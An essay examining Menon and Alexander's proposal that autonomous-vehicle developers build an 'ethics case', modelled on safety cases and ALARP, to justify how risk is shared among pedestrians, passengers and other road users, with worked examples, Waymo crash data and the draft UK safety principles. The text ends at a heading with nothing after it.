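# Catherine Menon's safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles

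## The proposal and the safety engineering behind it

The designers of an autonomous vehicle (AV), which performs the whole driving task itself, have to decide how much risk it will pose to its passengers, to pedestrians and to other drivers. They often cannot lower the risk to one group without raising it for another. Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2019), argue that developers are already making ethical decisions when they set these risks, but have had no way of recording the ethical reasons for them. They propose a remedy from safety engineering, where engineers have long had to set out a structured argument that a reactor or a weapons system is safe enough to use. A similar requirement for AVs could oblige developers to state whose risk they chose to reduce and to defend the choice.

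Menon and Alexander hold that a developer who picks a design that protects passengers but increases the risk to pedestrians should tell both groups, since neither can consent to a risk it doesn't know about. They concede that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and that a pedestrian can't tell how selfish the next driver will be, but they point to two differences. A driver in an emergency has about a second to act, and we judge the driver accordingly, whereas an engineer makes the same decision months earlier. The developer also takes over nearly all the risk in minute-by-minute driving without being personally exposed to the results. The first difference is more important. The second is a matter of degree, since companies that make brakes were never exposed to most of the harm that bad brakes do.

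Menon is a principal lecturer at the University of Hertfordshire. She previously worked as a safety-critical systems engineer in the defence and nuclear sectors, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 110* (2025). Alexander is a senior lecturer, according to the University of York's *Rob Alexander* page, and works on the safety analysis and testing of autonomous robots.

The proposal grew out of a narrower question about British safety law. In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013) argued that several designs for one system can all meet the legal standard for risk while distributing the risk differently. Menon and Alexander (2017) applied that finding to AVs in a conference paper, *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, and proposed an "ethics case" to go with the safety case. Their symposium paper, *Ethics and the safety of autonomous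 systems* (2018), summarised the position on ethics of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems and extended the discussion to medicine and defence. Their 2019 journal article added a process for building the ethics case during the vehicle's development. The three papers on ethics are conceptual and contain no trial on a real vehicle. In 2019 Menon and Alexander still listed a working case study as future work.

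### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a small driverless shuttle that circles a hospital site, the developer's main claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on that route. One sub-claim might be that it stops in time when someone steps out ten metres ahead, supported by the records of 500 braking tests. The developer then has to argue that this evidence is good enough. A sceptical regulator might ask whether the engineers tested on wet tarmac, or with a dummy stepping out from behind a parked ambulance. If they didn't, the developer must either run more tests or narrow the claim, for example by keeping the shuttle indoors when it rains.

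Engineers call the same kind of argument an assurance case when it concerns another property, such as security. The ethics case is an assurance case for the claim that an AV's behaviour is ethically appropriate where it operates.

The analogy between safety and ethics is limited when it comes to evidence. Tests can measure a vehicle's stopping distance and show that it behaves as its developers said it would, but they can't show whether it was fair to put passengers first. The rest of the case has to consist of reasons. Menon and Alexander make the more modest comparison that ethics, like safety, is a "limit concept". No engineer can guarantee that a system is absolutely safe or absolutely ethical, so in both fields the useful question is how far the system falls short and whether the developers have done what they reasonably could about it.

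### ALARP and the limits on individual risk

That question has a settled form in British law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires those who create a risk to control it "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call a risk that meets this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of the risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

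A precaution is therefore compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. No formula settles the cases in between, though the greater the initial risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. Inspectors usually don't need to weigh costs against benefits, because they can compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice. Little good practice exists for a new technology, so AV developers have to argue largely from first principles.

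HSE also puts a ceiling on the risk that any one person may have to bear. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets it at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". Above the ceiling, an activity is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. At about 1 in a million a year, the risk becomes "broadly acceptable", and between these levels people will tolerate it if it is ALARP. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely constrain industries, since most do much better. It still relies on the framework and says that the principles have not changed. However, HSE's remit is risk from work activities, so applying the figures to a family's AV on a public road would extend them beyond their intended use.

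This framework already relies on two moral ideas that HSE names, equity and utility. The ceiling rests on equity, the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The weighing below the ceiling rests mainly on utility, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Neither idea provides a way to choose between two designs that both pass.

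The 2013 paper shows how such a choice can arise. Menon and colleagues had examined real safety cases from several industries and found a common pattern of argument: the risk from each hazard is ALARP, therefore the risk from the whole system is ALARP. The inference isn't valid. On a submarine, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning, so engineers who deal with the hazards one at a time can miss a better arrangement of the whole. The paper offers an informal definition for the system as a whole. Let a design have total risk *R* and cost *C*, and let an alternative have a lower risk *R′* and cost *C′*. The first design is ALARP if no such alternative is cheaper, and if no dearer one offers enough extra safety for the money. With the signs rearranged for ease of reading, an alternative offers enough when

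(*R* − *R′*) / (*C′* − *C*) > *k*,

where *k* is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that would still oblige the developer to pay.

This test depends on total harm, regardless of who bears it. Two AV designs might cost the same and each cause ten serious injuries a year in some city, with no better design available. The first injures seven pedestrians and three passengers, while the second injures three pedestrians and seven passengers. Both designs are ALARP, and if nobody's individual risk exceeds the ceiling, the framework gives no reason to prefer either, though a pedestrian clearly has reason to prefer the second. Menon and colleagues call a stated approach to such trade-offs a risk profile, and the later papers treat the choice of a profile as an ethical decision.

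In 2018, Menon and Alexander went further, arguing that if a new system moves risk from some people to others, its developers must justify the transfer even when the total risk falls. Their example is an AV that has fewer collisions than a human driver but hits the smaller pedestrian whenever it cannot avoid a collision. They compare this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers overall mortality but harms a few vulnerable people. The comparison suggests that a transfer of risk can be acceptable if someone has justified it.

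If the new AV puts small pedestrians in more danger than human drivers did, they have a serious complaint. If they are safer than before but have gained less than taller people, their complaint is weaker and is about how fairly the benefit is shared. Menon and Alexander mention both an "absolute" and a "relative" increase in someone's share and ask for a justification in either case. That seems reasonable, but the two cases need different justifications.

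The regulator's own practice gives them some support, because HSE has acted on an uneven distribution of risk even when the average was low. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the level that counts as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

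### The trolley problem

Public argument about the ethics of AVs has mostly concerned the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In Foot's version the driver makes the choice. Menon and Alexander credit her with a version in which a bystander makes it, but Judith Jarvis Thomson added the bystander later. In the motoring version, an AV must hit one pedestrian or another, and the question is which one it should hit.

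By 2019 Menon and Alexander thought this puzzle had arguably crowded out more useful ones. They say that real instances are rare and that much of the public discussion assumes infeasible engineering. To face the choice as the puzzle describes it, an AV would need to determine in a fraction of a second that a collision was certain, who was standing on each side and how badly each would be hurt, and still have enough control of its steering to choose between them. More ordinary questions come up on every journey, such as how much risk AVs should be allowed to pose and how that risk falls on people of different ages and incomes.

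Ordinary driving behaviour deserves more attention than dramatic dilemmas mainly because a developer sets it once and a whole fleet then repeats it over millions of miles. A slight imbalance in who bears the risk can therefore add up to more injuries than all the dilemmas together. The rarity of the dilemmas is a weaker reason, since reactor meltdowns are also rare and nuclear engineers still need to plan for them.

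Menon and Alexander were less dismissive of the trolley problem in 2017, when they saw a "clear analogue" of it in AV behaviour and thought that developers would have to address it. The puzzle still appears in the 2019 article as a simple illustration of a hidden priority. The overall risk is the same whichever of two people the vehicle hits, so something other than overall risk must have determined the choice. This is the same problem as with the two ALARP designs, reduced to one victim each.

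### Engineering ethics and implemented ethics

When Menon and Alexander write that an AV "chooses" to do something, they mean that its developers made a choice that results in that behaviour. This leaves two kinds of ethics to assess. Engineering ethics consists of the professional principles that the developers follow, such as honesty, accuracy and respect for the public interest, which bodies like the Royal Academy of Engineering set down in codes. Implemented ethics consists of the ethical priorities realised in the vehicle's behaviour, such as how it balances a passenger's safety against a cyclist's, or safety against privacy.

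Ethical conduct by engineers doesn't guarantee that the vehicle they build will behave ethically. A team could report every failed test, hide nothing from the regulator and build an AV that puts its passengers first. A pedestrian could trust the team's records and still object to the vehicle. Professional codes cover how engineers work, and Menon and Alexander expect them to stop a team from knowingly designing something that violates basic rights, but the codes don't settle whose risk engineers should reduce first. There may be no consensus on that question, and what people find acceptable varies between countries and uses. In 2017 Menon and Alexander gave the example of defence, where engineers can follow their code fully and build a system whose behaviour many people consider wrong.

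Engineering ethics still matters to the argument because the evidence depends on it. If a team has falsified its braking tests, nobody should trust a conclusion that relies on them, however attractive the vehicle's priorities seem.

### What the authors leave out

Menon and Alexander do not recommend a moral theory. A developer who wants to minimise total harm could use their framework, and so could one who thinks certain duties hold whatever the consequences. This neutrality is limited, because they assume compliance with the UK Human Rights Act and the other national laws that implement the European Convention on Human Rights, which rules out some policies. Their insistence on disclosure and informed consent is also a moral position, though a widely shared one. Within those bounds, a developer could still produce a careful and honest ethics case for priorities that many people would reject.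 Menon and Alexander's main safeguard against this is a further requirement that the priorities fit the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the vehicle will run.

The 2019 article covers only vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district or fair weather, and a Level 5 vehicle does so without such limits. The proposal excludes cars that rely on a human to supervise or take over, so it does not address how much responsibility for the risk remains with the person behind the wheel.

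## Setting a pedestrian detector and choosing a release date

When developers adjust a pedestrian detector, they face something very like a choice between two designs with the same total risk and different victims. A detector typically gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a person, and the developers decide how high the score must be before the vehicle brakes. If they lower that threshold, the AV misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for shadows and drifting carrier bags. Menon and Alexander use the detector as an example of a safety measure that reduces one risk and increases another, because a car that brakes for "phantom" objects drives erratically and is more likely to have a collision.

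The two errors mostly hurt different people. A missed detection injures a pedestrian, while needless braking endangers the AV's passengers and whoever is driving behind. Suppose the developers choose the sensitivity that minimizes total injuries. At that setting, a slightly more sensitive detector would prevent about as many injuries to pedestrians as it would cause to people in vehicles. If it prevented more, the developers could reduce the total by raising the sensitivity further. If *P*(*s*) and *V*(*s*) are the risks to pedestrians and to people in vehicles at sensitivity *s*, the total is lowest where *P′*(*s*) = −*V′*(*s*). Small adjustments around that point barely change the total, but they move risk from one group to the other almost one for one. Even a developer who cares only about total harm must therefore choose from a range of nearly equivalent settings.

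Developers can easily leave the harm from extra braking out of a safety assessment, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for hitting an AV that stopped for no reason. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a robotaxi fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human-driven cars but is blamed for none of them. They argue that an AV should do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all its crashes. Otherwise a developer could make the detector more sensitive and improve the official record while more of the drivers behind got hurt.

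### Treating hazards together

A team that handles missed pedestrians and phantom braking as separate hazards may not notice the trade-off between them. The 2013 warning against clearing hazards one at a time therefore applies here. Menon and colleagues give the further reason that a safety measure may cost too much to justify for any single hazard but still be reasonable if it reduces several. For example, a better camera might reduce both missed pedestrians and phantom braking. If it costs too much for the injuries it prevents from either hazard alone, a team that assesses them separately will reject it both times, even though the combined benefit would justify buying it.

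According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, car companies also tend to treat a vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, doesn't explicitly require engineers to examine how unrelated hazards interact or to work out the vehicle's total risk. UL 4600, a standard specific to AVs, recommends adding the risks up.

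The 2013 cost test can oblige developers to buy such a camera if it prevents enough injuries for its price. The printed formula leaves out safer designs at the same price, but these must count too, because an improvement that costs nothing extra can't be called impracticable. Developers should therefore find out whether they can reasonably afford a better detector before they choose a threshold for the one they have, since a carefully chosen threshold doesn't justify using a poor camera.

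Once risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the law requires little more. Menon and colleagues note that nobody is legally obliged to look for a different design with the same total risk. A team could stop at an ALARP setting that puts much of the risk on pedestrians, without finding out that an equally safe setting would have put less on them.

### Two kinds of fairness

The figures in this example are invented. Human driving in a city poses a risk of 10 to pedestrians and 6 to vehicle occupants, measured in the same unit. Two AV designs cost the same to build.

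| | Risk to pedestrians | Risk to occupants | Total | Pedestrians' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Design X | 7 | 3 | 10 | 70% |
| Design Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

Neither AV is safer overall, so the cost test doesn't favour either. If no affordable design does better, both are ALARP. Design X follows what Menon and colleagues call "fairness in improvement", which gives every group a similar absolute reduction in risk, here 3. Design Y follows "fairness in outcome", which aims for a similar level of risk for everyone and so reduces the highest risk first. It lowers the risk to pedestrians by 5 and the risk to occupants by 1.

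The 2013 paper suggests using fairness in improvement when one group has good reason to bear more risk than another, as workers at a nuclear plant do compared with the public outside, and fairness in outcome when a group bears a disproportionate share without justification. On that reasoning, Y seems the better design for a city street. The occupants chose the journey and benefit from it, and it is hard to see why pedestrians should face more than twice their risk.

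However, fairness in outcome can leave some people worse off. If the occupants' risk had started at 4, design Y would have raised it to 5. In 2017, Menon and Alexander allowed for such an increase if another risk falls by at least as much, and the fall in the pedestrians' risk easily meets this condition. The occupants could still object that they were safer with human drivers.

Design X has a less obvious problem. Its equal cuts of 3 change the ratio of pedestrians to occupants from 10:6 to 7:3, which gives pedestrians a larger share of a smaller total. Yet in the 2017 paper, a developer is expected to choose fairness in improvement when the AV is meant to imitate a human driver and cause "no change in relative risk distribution". Keeping that distribution unchanged would require equal percentage cuts, which would leave pedestrians at 6.25 and occupants at 3.75 for the same total of 10.

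Equal absolute cuts preserve the order of the risks, which may be all Menon and Alexander meant when they wrote that some risks would stay higher and others lower. But in the same paper they also worried about a group's share of the risk rising while the total falls. Fairness in improvement, as they define it, has that effect on whichever group was in more danger to begin with. A developer who adopts it to keep the distribution of risk unchanged will in fact change the distribution, and should disclose this.

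### The other risk profiles

A manuscript of the 2019 article in the University of Hertfordshire's archive lists ten risk profiles, ending with the two fairness rules. Two others concern the size of a risk. A likelihood profile reduces the most common risks first, and a severity profile starts with rare catastrophes such as multi-car collisions. An exposure profile puts a chosen group first, for example children. Four more give priority to harm close to the vehicle, harm elsewhere on the road network, immediate harm, or total harm over the long term. The remaining profile puts risks from a particular cause first, such as hacking.

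The choice of profile affects how developers set the pedestrian detector. In the manuscript's scenarios, developers who want fewer accidents of any kind adopt the likelihood profile and a steady driving style, accepting that the AV will occasionally fail to identify an object. Developers who want fewer fatal accidents adopt the severity profile and make the detector more sensitive. A third team wants fewer poor people to be in road accidents. It combines the exposure profile with fairness in outcome, assuming that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are more likely to be poor than AV passengers, and accepts more false alarms and rougher driving. These priorities can lead to opposite changes in the detector's sensitivity, and each team could defend its setting with a consistent argument.

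A drawback of that flexibility is that a profile records what the developers have put first without showing that their reason was good. Four of the thirteen scenarios start openly from the developers' self-interest, such as their insurance costs or reputation.

One scenario is also wrong, because it contradicts the profile it recommends. Developers who want to meet emissions and carbon targets are told to use the time-critical profile, which puts reducing immediate harm ahead of reducing future harm. But the suggested implementation is to choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs straight away over one that may damage the environment later. A developer who followed the example would expose people near the road to irritants under a rule meant to protect them from immediate injury.

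The revised manuscript at the University of York drops the table of profiles and the scenarios. In it, Menon and Alexander say that constructing representative profiles is beyond the paper's scope. They keep the two fairness rules as earlier work and give developers three facts to record about each risk besides its size: who is exposed, how far away in space and time the harm occurs, and what causes it. They don't rank these facts, so a distant harm isn't automatically better or worse than a near one. The revision removes the mistake about emissions but leaves developers to write their own profiles from a list of headings. The ten profiles are best read as illustrations that Menon and Alexander withdrew, rather than as a finished method.

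### When to release the vehicles

The profile that favours the long-term total also raises the larger question of when AVs should be on the road at all. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued for releasing AVs as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers, because human drivers would go on killing people while developers perfected their vehicles. Menon and Alexander cite Kalra and Groves's estimate that early release would mean about 500,000 fewer road deaths over fifty years than a more conservative policy. Kalra and Groves made this forecast before driverless taxis had built up any substantial record, and it depended on guesses about how AVs would spread and improve.

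Menon and Alexander reply that a total of lives saved doesn't show whether risk has shifted from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which AVs kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable. Menon and Alexander's reply adds a condition for release, concerning who bears the risk, that a single total can't satisfy. It doesn't refute the forecast or show that developers should wait, since whether AVs meet the condition is a factual question. If pedestrians also become safer, the main risk-transfer objection to early release no longer applies.

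Some developers might want to go further than Kalra and Groves and release AVs before they have enough evidence that the vehicles are even as safe as human drivers, accepting some early casualties so that fewer people die later. The Hertfordshire manuscript includes this as the implementation of the long-term benefit profile, with a warning that accepting a higher short-term risk isn't current good practice and needs its own justification. In 2017 Menon and Alexander also said that developers should use this profile only to refine another, since they may be unable to show that the short-term risk is ALARP.

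The precedent comes from the nuclear industry, where guidance permits a temporary increase in risk if it brings a long-term reduction. Menon and colleagues give the example of decommissioning a deteriorating nuclear system, which may be dangerous for a while but prevents something worse. The comparison with roads is weak, because the people who live near a decaying plant bear the extra risk and are also the most likely to benefit once it is gone. Someone killed by an immature AV gains nothing from the lives it saves decades later. Koopman and Widen treat this as a transfer of risk between present and future road users, and add that anyone who relies on the later benefits has to discount them for the chance that they never arrive. A justification for early release would need to show that the expected benefits outweigh the harms and explain why present road users should bear more risk for the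 sake of future ones.

### Injuries by type of road user

Driverless cars have since covered enough miles to test part of the argument. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared the robotaxis of the American company Waymo with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The robotaxis had injury crashes involving pedestrians 92% less often than human drivers did, and those involving cyclists or motorcyclists 82% less often in each case. On 24 September 2026, when its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously, Waymo (2026) updated the reductions to 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Waymo's comparisons include crashes that were someone else's fault, so they should include the rear-end collisions that follow needless braking.

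On these figures, Waymo's injury crashes don't show Goodall's trade of pedestrians' lives for occupants'. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all much safer on average. But about 7% of the expected injury crashes remain for pedestrians and 18% for motorcyclists, so motorcyclists' risk has more than doubled relative to pedestrians'. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported an 84% reduction for both cyclists and motorcyclists, which suggests that differences of a couple of points mean little, but the gap between motorcyclists and pedestrians appears in both updates. Motorcyclists have the weaker kind of complaint, that they gained less from an improvement than others did.

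Waymo sorts its comparisons by type of crash, so when two cars collide, its figures don't separate injuries to the robotaxi's passengers from injuries to people in the other vehicle. The data therefore can't show whether Waymo's own passengers gained more or less than pedestrians did, and one would need to know that to tell a design like X from a design like Y. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the American regulator, but it compares only the mix of crash types and uses no mileage, so it can't supply the missing injury rates.

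Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than four deaths over Waymo's 270 million. Crash records also leave out the harm an AV does without hitting anyone. Menon and Alexander had worried about AVs that fail to pull over for emergency vehicles, and Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the city's highest rates of emergency calls. Nobody has definitively shown that the interference injured anyone, but any injuries would be spread unevenly across the city.

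Waymo's record gives the RAND argument limited support. It shows that driverless cars can be far safer than human drivers for several groups at once, so a developer needn't assume that greater overall safety means more danger for pedestrians. But Kalra and Groves defended releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A company whose cars are 10% safer overall couldn't use Waymo's figures to show that its cars are safe for pedestrians.

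### The British safety standard

British law now sets a higher standard than a slight improvement on the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain safer with them than without them. The section that sets these aims doesn't cover how risk should fall on different groups. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement and it has taken effect.

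The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which excludes the drunk and distracted people who lower the average. An AV only 10% safer than the average driver might well fail. The government rejected a higher standard, partly on a milder version of the RAND argument, that a stricter standard would delay AVs and their expected safety benefits.

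Unlike the Act, the draft addresses distribution. Under its sixth principle, AVs should improve road safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. This partly meets Menon and Alexander's concern, since a developer could no longer rely on the total alone.

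The word "disproportionate" weakens the protection. In its commentary on the draft, the government says that the overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out any increase in a group's risk. The policy notes that accompanied the original Bill also set a stronger standard, which the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) described as a fairness principle under which AVs would not adversely affect vulnerable road users. The draft principle would apparently allow a proportionate increase, but it doesn't say proportionate to what. If design Y raised the occupants' risk from 4 to 5 while halving the pedestrians' risk from 10, a developer could argue that the increase was proportionate, and a passenger could disagree.

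It would also be hard to check compliance before release. The government declined to set a numerical target because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, so assessors will look mainly at how the vehicle behaves. They could observe whether an AV gives cyclists enough room, but they couldn't measure from a small pilot whether cyclists bear a larger share of the risk than before. Designs X and Y also both reduce the risk to both groups, so the sixth principle would permit either.

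## Building the ethics case for a driverless taxi near a school

A developer would therefore have to choose between designs X and Y on other grounds, and Menon and Alexander want developers to state those grounds in the ethics case.

The case takes its structure from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for managing safety. As Menon and Alexander summarise it, a safety argument has to satisfy four principles. Engineers must define safety requirements that address the system's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into more detailed ones, meet the requirements, and find and mitigate hazardous behaviour. The ethics version replaces safety requirements with ethics requirements, and hazardous behaviour with behaviour that conflicts with the ethics requirements.

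The first principle is harder to check for ethics than for safety. Safety requirements have to address hazards, so a reviewer can go through the list of hazards and look for any that the engineers have missed. Ethics has no comparable list. In 2018, Menon and Alexander asked only that developers define their ethics requirements, so a developer could satisfy the principle with bad ones. The 2019 version adds that the requirements must be "appropriate" and leaves the rest of the case to show that they are.

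In 2017, Menon and Alexander supported the main claim, that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate, with three others: the engineers followed professional ethics, the vehicle's priorities were properly specified and fitted local norms, and the design kept the vehicle's behaviour close enough to those priorities. The third claim was broad, and no part of it specifically required tests of the finished vehicle. A year later they split it into separate claims about design, testing and remaining conflicts. The 2019 article kept the resulting five claims, labelled A1 to E1.

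### The five claims

Menon and Alexander mention a school only in passing, to illustrate that people expect different behaviour there than on a motorway. The following example is invented. A company wants to run driverless taxis past a primary school and requires that children near the school face no more risk from the taxis than from human drivers.

Claim A1 is that the engineers defined and followed proper professional standards. The company could support it with audits, training records and a test log that includes failed runs. An auditor might compare the log with the raw recordings from the test track to see whether anyone had left one out.

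Claim B1 has two parts, and the first is that the company has specified its priorities adequately. "No more risk than from human drivers" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether the comparison is with careful drivers or with commuters who are late for work, and whether it applies to each taxi or to the traffic as a whole. If the service increases traffic on the street by a fifth, children could be in more danger overall even though each taxi is as safe as the average car. The company might therefore require that each taxi be at least as safe per mile as a careful driver and that the total risk to children not rise.

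The second part of B1 is that these priorities comply with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place. The test is what the public would reasonably expect of an AV there, which may differ from what human drivers do. If local drivers often drive at 25 mph in a 20 mph zone, the taxi shouldn't copy them. Evidence could include traffic law, a consultation with parents and teachers, and a record of objections. Parents might well say that a machine should be safer than a person. In 2018 Menon and Alexander expected some people to accept autonomous systems only if they reduced risk significantly. If parents did say this, the company's requirement would fail B1, and the company would have to set a stricter one.

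Claim C1 is that engineers preserve the intent of the priorities when they turn them into a risk profile and then into design requirements. The profile might put preventing harm to children first, even if this makes the taxi brake more often and its passengers arrive later. The design requirements might include a speed limit at the school gate and a target for the pedestrian detector.

The company can easily lose the intent at this stage. Suppose the target is to detect 99.5% of pedestrians, and children make up a tenth of the pedestrians in the test recordings. A detector that finds 99.9% of adults and 98% of children scores 99.7% overall and passes, although it misses one child in fifty. To support C1, the company would need a separate target for children, including those partly hidden by parked cars.

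Claim D1 is that the taxi meets the ethics requirements. The evidence could come from simulations and from track tests in which child-sized dummies step out from behind parked cars, with documents linking each test to the requirement it supports. Direct evidence about injuries would be much harder to get. If careful drivers injure one child every two million miles on such streets, the company would need about six million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its taxis are no worse. On a half-mile stretch with 1,000 taxi journeys a day, that would take 33 years. The company could combine data from many schools, but it would have to argue that their streets are similar. In practice it would have to rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as lower speeds and faster reactions.

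D1 therefore goes beyond what the company could prove before release. The 2018 version of claim E1 allowed for this because it covered any conflict between the vehicle's behaviour and its intended ethics, and developers were to reduce such conflicts as far as reasonably practicable. The 2019 version covers only "emergent" behaviour, which appears when the vehicle learns or its surroundings change. The case no longer has an obvious place for a shortfall the company already knows about at release, so the older wording was better in this respect.

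In 2018 Menon and Alexander set aside systems that keep learning, as infeasible in the short term, but they included them in 2019. A taxi that kept learning might begin to slow down less because children at the kerb nearly always wait. Children might also discover that the taxis always stop, and start stepping out in front of them for fun. To support E1, the company could review the taxis' speeds at the gate every term, collect reports of near misses from the crossing patrol, and reassess the route whenever the school changes its hours or entrances.

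### The seven phases

The 2019 article also sets out a process for building the case alongside the vehicle.

| Phase | Work for the school route | Claim supported | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineering ethics | Examine the engineers' standards and conduct | A1 | The project may stop |
| 2. Local norms | Find out what people expect of a driverless taxi there | B1, in part | |
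| 3. Ethics requirements | Set priorities, agree a risk profile and derive design requirements | The rest of B1, and C1 | Repeat phase 3 if the priorities don't fit the norms |
| 4. Implementation | Build the taxi to the requirements | None | |
| 5. Verification and validation | Test the taxi against the ethics requirements | D1 | Return to phase 3 |
| 6. Monitoring | Look for new behaviour after release | E1 | Return to phase 2 |
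| 7. Withdrawal | Take the taxi out of service | None | |

In the York manuscript, Menon and Alexander write that phase 3 supports a "Claim C2", but the template has no C2, and they presumably meant C1. They also expect phases 3 to 5 to overlap in practice.

The return to phase 2 is a good feature of the process. If children start playing games with the taxis, a software fix may not be enough, because nobody asked parents beforehand how a taxi should respond to a child who is playing with it. The company has to find out what people now expect. Menon and Alexander don't say whether the taxis should keep running in the meantime. Near a school, sending them along another street would be sensible.

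The loop after failed tests is more worrying. It leads back to the phase in which the team writes its requirements, so a company whose taxi has failed could weaken the requirement instead of improving the taxi. Only the check against local norms protects against this. Before release, the process provides for a hard stop only over the engineers' professional conduct. A team whose priorities keep failing the norms check repeats phase 3, and the process has no step at which the team must conclude that the taxi shouldn't serve the school. Ethical objections can lead to withdrawal in phase 7, after the taxi has already been on the road.

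### Self-interested priorities

A company could also use the process to build a thorough case for selfish priorities. Menon and Alexander think commercial interests are likely to affect how AVs behave, and cite findings that potential customers want an AV to put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's. Only claim B1 gives a reviewer grounds to reject such priorities, because A1, C1, D1 and E1 cover only whether the company carries out its priorities honestly and faithfully.

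Near a school, B1 would probably work well, since hardly anyone would defend risking a child's life to save a passenger from a bruise. It is less useful when local people disagree. Parents may want the taxis to crawl past the gate all day, while other residents want the traffic to move. Menon and Alexander require the company to address competing ethical motives and justify its specification, so it couldn't ignore either group, but it could still choose the answer that suits it. The company would also gather the evidence about local norms and judge whether it had complied with them.

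### Disclosure without a right to refuse

The company could publish its priorities on its website and on a notice by the school gate, but a seven-year-old can't give informed consent to them, and a parent who objects may have no other route to school. Menon and Alexander say only that disclosure is necessary for informed consent, which is true, but the five claims don't give anyone a way to withhold consent.

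They also cite a Singaporean study in which the people most likely to benefit from AVs, who had high incomes and lived in cities, were more willing to accept the risks. They cite other research suggesting that people on low incomes were more likely to trust machines than to question the principles behind them. Families with little to gain from the taxis might therefore be the least likely to challenge a notice at the school gate.

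Their reply that today's traffic lacks consent too shows that AVs aren't uniquely bad in this respect, but not that anyone has consented to them. Disclosure is easier to defend as a way of holding the company to account, because parents who know the taxi's priorities can complain to the council or campaign against the route. In 2018 Menon and Alexander suggested that an explanation of a vehicle's ethical behaviour should arguably form part of its certification. That would be an improvement, because a certifier can refuse to approve the taxi and a pedestrian can't.

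### Arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected to safety cases in general, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The objection applies at least as strongly to an ethics case, because fewer test results can prove its authors wrong. Even an honest engineer who believes that the taxis are good for the neighbourhood may give too much weight to the parents who agree.

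One partial remedy is to include the doubts in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) does this in a sketch of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It records specific doubts, called defeaters, and treats them as a sign that the argument is incomplete. A defeater in the taxi's case might be that the company ran all its track tests in summer, with no dummies in dark winter coats. The company would then have to run more tests or admit the gap.

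The defence standard has a further principle, about confidence, where such doubts would fit. Menon and Alexander left it out of the ethics version because they saw no immediate equivalent, though they planned to return to it. Writing down doubts would help most if someone with no stake in the launch did it. Menon and Alexander note that a regulator can scrutinise an assurance case, but none of their seven phases includes an independent reviewer.

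### A template with fixed moral principles

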